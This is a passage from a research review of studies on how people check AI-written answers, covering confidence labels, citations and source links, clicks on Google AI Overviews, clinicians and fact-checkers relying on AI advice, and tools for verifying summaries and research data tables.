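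He, Hemmer and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. On the three claims with misleading advice, working through the steps led to better results than merely seeing them, but made no difference on average compared with seeing only the verdict. Compared with seeing only the verdict, people did better on one of these claims, worse on another and about the same on the third. They also did worse on the claims that the AI got right. People who judged the individual steps accurately had better final results, but they may simply have been better at fact-checking.

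### Confidence labels and warning marks

A label can warn readers about a doubtful answer without giving a verdict. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. One gave the drug's starting dose as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. The answer had either nothing below it or one of several indicators, such as a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage or a row of source icons.

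People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers at 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The indicator and the answer's actual correctness therefore had similarly small effects on people's ratings.

The researchers showed high and low confidence indicators with both correct and wrong answers, so the indicators could not help anyone tell which answers were correct. The experiment shows how much an indicator can sway people, but not how useful an accurate one would be. The differences in trust between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, as one would expect, because the indicator then gave them no further information. Trust fell by 1.4 points when people learned the answer was wrong and rose by less than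 half a point when they learned it was right.

People also interpret confidence scores differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was correct. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work. Someone who reads "85%" that way has less reason to check the answer, even though the score was meant to show that it could be wrong.

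Unlike a label under a whole answer, marks on individual passages show the reader where to look, but studies of them have had mixed results. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. The marks may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at spotting errors. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which highlights did help users catch errors.

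### Links between claims and sources

PaperTrail is a tool that helps researchers check a chatbot's answers about scientific papers. It splits the answers and the papers into claims and matches them. Clicking a claim in an answer brings up the matching claim in a paper, with the evidence for it. The tool also shows which claims in the answer have no match and which relevant claims in the papers the answer left out.

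Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler tool that linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to verbatim passages. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler tool, a significant difference. The amount of editing was almost the same. The researchers measured it with a reliance score:

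$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{\text{number of word changes}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

A score of 1 means someone did not change the draft. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler tool, so people changed about a quarter of the words with each tool.

This score doesn't show whether people corrected more errors. Suppose a draft says a Mars settlement has a crew of 63 instead of 36. Correcting the number changes one word and leaves the score above 0.99, while polishing the style of every sentence lowers the score much more and may correct nothing. An experiment on correction would need drafts with known errors and a count of the errors people fixed.

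Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because the researchers didn't measure how accurate the AI's answers were. Some of the drop may have come from annoyance with the tool. People rated PaperTrail as less usable, and with both tools, those who gave low usability ratings also tended to report low trust.

The conditions made it hard for participants to act on any doubts. The links were attached to the chatbot's answers, not the draft, so someone who found an unsupported claim in an answer still had to look for it in the text they were editing. The tool was slow, and the instructions suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." People may need marks on the text they are correcting and enough time to use them.

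*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks each claim in a summary as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and highlights the relevant sentences in the sources. Eighteen people used it to check summaries of 60 documents. They completed an average of 8.6 out of ten tasks correctly when the tool arranged the documents on a map, compared with 6.3 when it listed them in a column. With the better of two maps, they finished in about 8 minutes instead of 12.

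The labels and highlights were the same in every version, so the improvement came from the layout. Most of the improvement was on tasks about the whole collection, such as naming its topics or estimating how many documents covered a given topic. The maps made little or no difference to finding contradicted or unsupported claims, which people could find by looking for the checker's labels. The study didn't test whether people would notice a wrong label.

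### Judging news after the AI is gone

A display that helps people with today's claims could leave them better or worse at judging tomorrow's without help. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for four weeks in an online study from the MIT Media Lab. The participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they took these steps:

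1. They judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and had access to Google search, then judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by an average of 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

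This does not clearly show a lasting loss of skill. The judgements people made at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot, are a better test of what lasted. These were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, which could be chance (p = 0.127). Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired or briefly dependent on the chatbot after using it, and partly recovered between sessions. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items could account for some of the decline.

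The decline in accuracy after using the chatbot was almost entirely on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, though it should have risen if people had simply become more trusting. They seem instead to have become worse at telling real from fake, at least for the rest of the session. In the Google DeepMind experiment, by contrast, unaided reviewers became more accurate from the first wave to the last.

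The design gave people little reason to watch for errors. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the six items that the AI had misjudged, and they told the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. By the end, 27% of participants had gone from doubting the chatbot to believing that it was teaching them to detect false news. One participant was less convinced and wrote of the checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

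A chatbot that asks questions might do less damage than one that supplies answers. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate on fake items during the discussion but more accurate on new fakes afterwards. But Rani and colleagues tested many correlations, and the one for later accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.047). They also did not assign people to different styles of conversation, so it is unclear whether the questions caused the higher accuracy afterwards.

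## Observation: whether people open the sources they are given

Most people who read AI-written answers get links to sources but aren't paid to open them. Browsing records show how often they open them anyway, and experiments show how links affect readers who don't open them.

### Clicks on AI summaries

Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results, with links to the pages the summary cites. Pew Research Center logged the web addresses that 900 American adults visited in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025). About 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one, and clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

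The 1% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers repeated the searches in April and compared the links they found with the next address in each person's log, so they would have missed real clicks if Google had changed a summary's sources in the meantime. They also counted only the first three sources in each summary. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) add in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have left the sources unopened on 97% of visits.

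Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, so the logs alone can't establish that summaries cause people to click less. Chapekis and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for the type of search and each person's habits. Agarwal and Sen (2026) provide stronger evidence from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. About 1,000 people installed a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search when they could see it and 0.61 when they couldn't, a reduction of 38%. Agarwal (2026) later revised the reduction to 39.8%. These click rates are higher than Pew's partly because they count every click and because the participants were active desktop users.

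An ordinary search result can also reveal a mistake in a summary. Overviews reduce clicks on those results, so people are less likely to come across a correction by accident.

### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a UK survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for a publishers' association. In it, 34% of people said they would click at least one link when asked about a Google search with an AI Overview. The figure was 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and 26% for ChatGPT.

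These are statements of intention, and people may overestimate how careful they would be. The two kinds of study also count different things. Pew's figure is a share of visits, and the Ipsos figures are shares of people. In Pew's data, 58% of the panel saw at least one summary during the month, which works out at roughly 31 visits each. If everyone had a 1% chance of clicking a source on each visit, the share who clicked at least once in the month would be

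$$1-0.99^{31}\approx 27\%$$

About a quarter of people could therefore truthfully say that they click on sources, even though they ignore them 99% of the time. The real share is probably lower, because a few people are likely to make most of the clicks.

About a third of the people surveyed said they wouldn't need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third said the same if they completely distrusted it. Almost 40% of people who used AI Mode daily finished their search without leaving it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Reeves concludes that habit makes people complacent, but people who are satisfied with AI answers may use AI Mode more often.

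### Trust in unopened citations

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if nobody reads the source. In a preregistered experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI Overviews on nine questions about subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some people saw the answers without references, and others saw them with references, some of which were valid and some broken or invented. References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid. When each question was analyzed separately, the increase was significant on only three of the nine.

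In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people were given relevant web pages, and others were given random pages from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five.

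Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with bad citations less than those with good ones. The type of bad citation may explain the difference, because a random web address can look out of place at first glance, while an invented reference may look right until someone tries to open it. When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

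People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (10%), and a "check" just meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. But 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

Both experiments measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers. To find out whether citations lead people to accept errors, researchers need answers they know are wrong.

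### Sources beside wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or factual questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants often found the AI's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones.

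| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence when the AI was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

When the AI gave no explanation, sources reduced people's agreement with its wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised their agreement with its correct ones by six. The sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong, even though most people still gave the wrong answer. So sources can increase trust, as they did in the other two experiments, and still improve decisions.

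Few people opened the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did, and people opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 19.5% of the time if there were no sources, 24.2% if there were sources but they didn't open them, and 37.0% if they opened one. These figures give a rough idea of where the benefit came from:

$$0.75\,(24.2-19.5)+0.25\,(37.0-19.5)\approx 3.5+4.4=7.9 \text{ points}$$

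On this estimate, more than half of the improvement came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a source. Reading could have contributed less than this, because people chose when to click, and those who clicked may already have doubted the answer. The smaller rise among people who opened nothing could be due to the web addresses, differences between the people, or chance.

People who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when the AI was wrong. They took 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1 minutes for people who did not open one. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they led to whole pages, where people had to find the relevant passage themselves.

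### How the layout affects reading

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of showing sources to 372 people who wrote short essays with an AI's help. Depending on the layout, each source's title, web domain and a short extract appeared in a list that people had to expand, when the mouse passed over a citation, below each answer, or in a sidebar level with the citation.

| Layout | Times people hovered over source details | Times people opened a source to read | Citations in the essay |
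|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Pop-up card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

These are averages per person. The instructions required everyone to cite at least four different sources, so most people who used the pop-up cards must have cited pages they had never opened. They may have relied on the extract, which could be enough for a simple fact. Hovering is weak evidence of reading, because the mouse can pass over a sidebar by accident.

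The layout had no significant effect on trust, but it did affect the essays' critical-thinking scores, which a language model assigned. Compared with the expandable list, the sidebar was associated with lower scores when the AI gave few citations and higher scores when it gave many. The two layouts had equal overall scores at roughly 18 citations, and participants saw about 26 on average. However, He and Liu tested many outcomes, didn't control how many citations each person saw, and didn't measure whether people found errors.

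### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Opening a source is more useful if it contains the information the reader needs. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked whether the pages cited in Overviews support the claims made there. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected 7,583 Overviews. They downloaded the cited pages, then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each Overview into claims and compare every claim with the full text of all those pages.

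Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One contradicted claim in an Overview was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In both errors, the model overstated how well a page supported a claim. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers couldn't use pages from social media and video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those sites supported every missing or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures also looked wrong because the pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

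The unsupported claims were spread across 58% of the Overviews. Oumi, an AI company, similarly found that about half of Overviews contained facts that their sources didn't support. Its figure is higher than one in nine partly because it counts whole answers rather than individual claims.

Oumi also found that the linked pages often didn't fully support correct answers. It used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Search Engine Land reports. Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had introduced a newer model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Someone who followed the links would therefore often have failed to confirm a correct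 answer. Google objected, in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the benchmark was full of errors, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions didn't resemble real searches.

Support was much weaker in an audit of health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and used Oumi's checker, HallOumi, to compare the Overviews with their sources. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages.

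Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but from only 74 Overviews about trending searches. The audit's questions were long and detailed, averaging 44 words, and may be harder to answer from existing pages. The audit also tested larger units of text and compared each statement only with the pages cited for it. HallOumi was sometimes too strict, but the 56.7% figure already corrects for its mistakes.

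Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against criteria written by physicians. Answers with better source support were no more accurate. Opening the sources can show whether an Overview reports them accurately, but on these questions accurate reporting was not a useful guide to whether the medical advice was right.

### From ordinary readers to reviewers

The share of people or answers involved in checking varies widely with the task and the definition:

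| Study | What counted as checking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a source in a summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 10% of answers, 42% of people |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 26% of answers, 39% of people |
| Reeves | Saying they would click a link in a search with an Overview | 34% of people |

Most people in Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' experiment opened every document, so Pew's 1% is a poor estimate of what a professional reviewer would do. A reviewer has a duty to check and may have to sign off the result, unlike someone looking up a shop's opening hours, who has little reason to check. But the low rates suggest that an organisation shouldn't count providing a link as a check unless it knows that reviewers open it.

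Placing a passage beside the claim removes two steps, opening the page and finding the relevant lines. Suppose a reviewer opens the links for 30% of false claims, finds the relevant lines on 80% of those pages, and recognises the error in 80% of those cases. The reviewer catches

$$0.30\times0.80\times0.80\approx 19\%$$

of the false claims. If the system instead shows a passage, picks the right one 80% of the time, and the reviewer reads 90% of the passages, the reviewer catches

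$$0.80\times0.90\times0.80\approx 58\%$$

These numbers are invented, and none of the studies in the table compared a passage with a link to the same page. People might skip the passages, or trust a claim more just because it has a quotation beside it. The advantage of passages depends mainly on how often reviewers would have opened the links. A reviewer who opened every link would catch 64% of the false claims in this example, slightly more than with the passages, but would probably take much longer.

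## Studies of professionals: fact-checkers, clinicians and researchers

Most of the experiments so far tested crowdworkers on claims they knew little about. Doctors and professional fact-checkers know the subject and are responsible for the result, which could make them harder to mislead, but they may have only minutes to spend on it. Researchers have tested this most in medicine, where experience helps, but even very experienced clinicians follow some wrong advice.

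### Experience and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

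| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole mammogram, so they didn't lack evidence. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each drop comes from losing a helpful suggestion.

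Studies with a baseline found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

The AI in the mammogram experiment was also wrong far more often than a good product would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists saw 5,264 AI predictions, of which 120 were wrong. A pathologist became less accurate by adopting the AI's error in 12 cases, which is a tenth of the wrong predictions and about one in 440 of all predictions. Some of the other 108 wrong predictions may have done no harm only because the pathologist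 would have been wrong anyway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found that in about 7% of cases AI advice led people to make errors they would probably not have made alone. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few errors to detect an effect. It did seem to shift people's answers further towards the AI's wrong ones.

Experts have not reliably achieved complementarity with AI either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians working with language models did not clearly outperform the models alone. Who benefits also depends on skill. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Similarly, evidence helped newcomers but not practised reviewers in the Google DeepMind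 experiment.

### Physicians who could read the sources

None of these studies gave clinicians passages to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did so with 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years after their training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

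1. They chose an answer without help.
2. They saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system that ran on the model Llama-4 Scout, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

CORA gave its choice of answer but no explanation, so its display was close to the combination that the Google DeepMind experiment left out. The published counts make it possible to work out how the physicians did on the questions CORA got right and on those it got wrong:

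| | Correct without help | Correct after seeing CORA's answer and passages |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |
| All 736 decisions | 71% | 83% |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians changed 17 decisions from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. They did about as badly on these questions as Si and colleagues' crowdworkers did when given a wrong explanation. CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time overall, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying them.

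The physicians did use the passages. When they started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 decisions if they thought a passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 if they didn't. When they started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some.

Chanda and colleagues write that resistance to wrong advice "fell" from 92% to 34.8% when the advice appeared to have support. That wording implies that the passages caused the change, which the experiment can't establish. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. The percentages also come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and that no group saw the answer without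 citations. Without such a group, it's unclear whether the passages made wrong answers more or less persuasive.

They also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but an outdated textbook may plainly support an answer that the exam counts as wrong. A physician could then read the passage correctly and still be misled.

The test favoured CORA because it used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original pool. The test also differed from clinical practice because the physicians had to rate every passage before continuing and were told not to look anything up. In a clinic, a busy doctor could skip the passages, or open a guideline and find the mistake.

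### Summaries linked to patient records

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of heart-failure patients' histories, with references to the original notes. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using only the full record for some patients and both the record and the summary for others.

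With the summary, the physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. Without it, they took 10.30 minutes and answered 88.1% correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because there were so few physicians, the range of possible effects is wide. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that the summary could save nearly three minutes per patient or add one, and could lower accuracy by up to five percentage points.

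Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster. The summary may have saved them time, but they may also have relied on it most for patients with the simplest histories. Practice had a clearer effect, with the average time falling from 12.5 minutes for the first patient to 8.6 for the last. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but the overall timings did not confirm this.

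Clinicians' impressions of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages also differed from the measured time savings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they sent. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

Correcting mistakes can use up the time that a draft saves. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (Park, Sather and colleagues, 2026), a breast-surgery team used GPT-4o to summarise 62 patients' outside records, with the file name and page number for each source. Staff reported errors in 25 summaries (40%), including 13 where the error could have affected treatment. One summary gave the wrong side for the cancer, and another did not mention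 that a clip marking the biopsy site had moved.

The staff did not report a significant change in mental load or time pressure, but only 15 people answered the survey before the trial and 8 after it. One wrote that preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". Another pointed out that proofreading a machine's summary was a new step.

Most of the imaging errors were omissions, and staff rated 45% of the summaries poorly for thoroughness. Links don't help much with omissions, because a reviewer can confirm every linked statement and still not learn that the record also contains an MRI result. Finding a missing result means reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot. It also cites good evidence for human review in general,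 which cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The 40% is probably an underestimate, because it includes only the errors that staff noticed. Three of the six surgeons who answered the first survey said they read the assistant's summary before the patient's chart, so an error that the assistant missed could affect how they read the chart. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI's responses, and that overseeing cardiologists usually identified them. This trial's 6.5% figure has a similar limitation, because it comes from cardiologists' own reports and leaves out any errors they missed.

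A checker can also find errors in what experts write. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had Gemini and GPT models audit cancer-treatment guidelines. The models identified a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged problems that human reviewers had missed, including mathematically invalid scoring formulas. They did this only when told to look for errors; when asked to update a guideline, they tended to copy its existing mistakes.

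### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers publish their reasoning as well as their verdict, so a tool that gives only a verdict leaves most of their work undone. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten professionals from five continents in mid-2024 about how they work and what they need from automated tools. Their main requests were:

- **Steps they can repeat.** They wanted to know which search terms the tool had used, which sources it had checked and why it had chosen them, so that readers could retrace the check.
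- **Primary sources.** They look for court documents, official data or the person who made the claim. Automated checkers often rely on Wikipedia and news articles.
- **The exact evidence.** They wanted the relevant passage, or the seconds of a video that show manipulation.
- **Reasons for uncertainty.** One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a warning that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

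The fact-checkers were less demanding about tools that find claims to check. A poor suggestion at that stage does little harm, and other tools may catch what one misses. Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) had a similar complaint to the fact-checkers'. Their doubts about language models often arose because they couldn't see how a model had gathered the evidence for its diagnosis.

Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, held design sessions with 22 professional fact-checkers, who came up with 11 ideas for tools. These went beyond verifying claims and included monitoring misinformation, preparing for false claims before they spread, noticing one's own biases and writing reports together. Liu and colleagues attribute the limited use of automated verification partly to its narrow scope, since many tools handled only one subject, such as COVID-19 or economic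 statistics. Narrow scope is less of a limitation now that general models can search the web.

Interviews and design sessions are good evidence of what professionals will accept, but not of what makes them more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists. Nobody has yet tested whether the features on the fact-checkers' list would do better. The fact-checkers' descriptions of existing tools are also out of date. One interviewee had found that ChatGPT, using a model from 2024 or earlier, gave wrong answers about Ukrainian public figures. But fact-checkers would want to retrace a check however good the model was, because they have to convince readers who can't see inside it.

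Professional organisations also have safeguards that experiments on individuals leave out. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team must agree before an article appears. An American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check on one story about seven times as the drafts changed. A second reader may catch a mistake that the first accepted from an AI, unless both work from the same AI output.

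### Fact-checking in overnight batches

Mike Caulfield (2026) argues in *Manual fact-checking is over* that AI has already changed the order of work. Caulfield, who has written a student guide to fact-checking and spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, ran his latest system overnight on 82 photos from the social network X. It wrote a fact-check of each one, with links to its sources. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process.

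Caulfield's best example is a picture that supposedly shows Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The system found an interview suggesting that the two met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not reach North American shops until June 2005. He says even an experienced fact-checker might not think to look up the Xbox release date.

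The examples are impressive, and readers can follow the links to check them, but they don't establish how often the system is wrong. Caulfield read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but he was judging his own tool, gave no error count and did not compare the tool with people checking the same photos. Even if he had found no errors, a sample of 82 would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.6%. The system also couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-made images, so Caulfield added that test to a few checks himself.

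He writes that the output still "requires human validation", so his position is closer to that of the interviewed fact-checkers than the title suggests. He expects the AI to search and write the first draft, and a person to approve it. His system's linked sources meet some of the fact-checkers' requests, though the published examples don't list the searches that found nothing. He doesn't address how well a person can validate 82 finished articles in a short sitting when each opens with a confident verdict. Arya and colleagues' trial with professional fact-checkers did not test this.

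*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that drafts Community Notes, the corrections that X attaches to posts. DiResta found that many websites obstruct bots, which makes it harder for an automated checker to reach its sources. X shows a note publicly only after enough people with differing views have rated it fair and accurate, so humans review the AI's draft before it is published.

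Reviewing a note after it has been proposed can be too late to stop it from spreading. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note claiming that a news clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong and X's system never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

### Tables of research data

Researchers who collect data from hundreds of articles face a more repetitive kind of checking. Bölücü, Irons and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*, describe SCILIRE, a system from CSIRO that fills in a table from scientific papers and helps researchers correct it. For each entry, a researcher can see three kinds of help:

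- a score for how closely the entry matches the words of the paper
- the three paragraphs that BM25 ranks highest, with matching words in bold
- an explanation from a language model, if the researcher asks for one

SCILIRE also lets the researcher open the paper. These options closely resemble the aids in Irons and colleagues' experiment, where people caught more errors with three paragraphs than with an explanation. SCILIRE lets people choose which to use, and some of its users preferred the paragraphs while others went straight to the paper.

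The match score is quick to read but easy to misunderstand, because a wrong entry can match the paper's words perfectly. For example, if a paper describes one trial with a 50 mg dose and another with a 200 mg dose, a table entry of 200 mg for the first trial would still match.

The entries need checking. Bölücü and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on 18 existing datasets, counting a record as correct only if the whole record was right. The average F1 score was 16 out of 100 without examples and 22 when the system could draw on corrected records from other papers. This measure is strict, but it matters to researchers who need complete records.

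Four groups of scientists used SCILIRE in their own work. The next table compares the first round of checking with the last round of the pilot phase, when the system could use the scientists' earlier corrections as examples.

| Subject | Papers checked | Values edited, first and last round | Minutes per paper, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 42 | 30%, 20% | 6, 7 |
| Environmental studies | 20 | 35%, 3% | 13, 3 |
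| Biochemistry | 18 | 7%, 5% | 11, 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 15 | 12%, 25% | 6, 9 |

Bölücü and colleagues state that both edits and time fell in three of the four cases, but in their figures, edits fell in three and time fell in only two. The environmental results look best, but fewer edits in less time could mean that the system had improved, that the scientist had become quicker, or that the scientist was checking less carefully. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of the remaining errors, which neither this study nor the test of PaperTrail included.

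Users estimated that SCILIRE could halve the time for a review, or cut two or three months of work to one. No group did the same task without it, so the time savings were not measured. Scale is a stronger argument for the tool, because the agricultural scientist had more than 6,000 papers to cover and could not have attempted the task by hand. The resulting dataset was imperfectly checked, but without the tool there would realistically have been no dataset.

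The biochemists were looking for rare reports of particular effects of plant compounds, so most cells in their table were correctly empty. Their low edit rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The serious mistake for them is a blank cell where the paper does report an effect, and the match score can't catch it because a blank cell has no text to compare.
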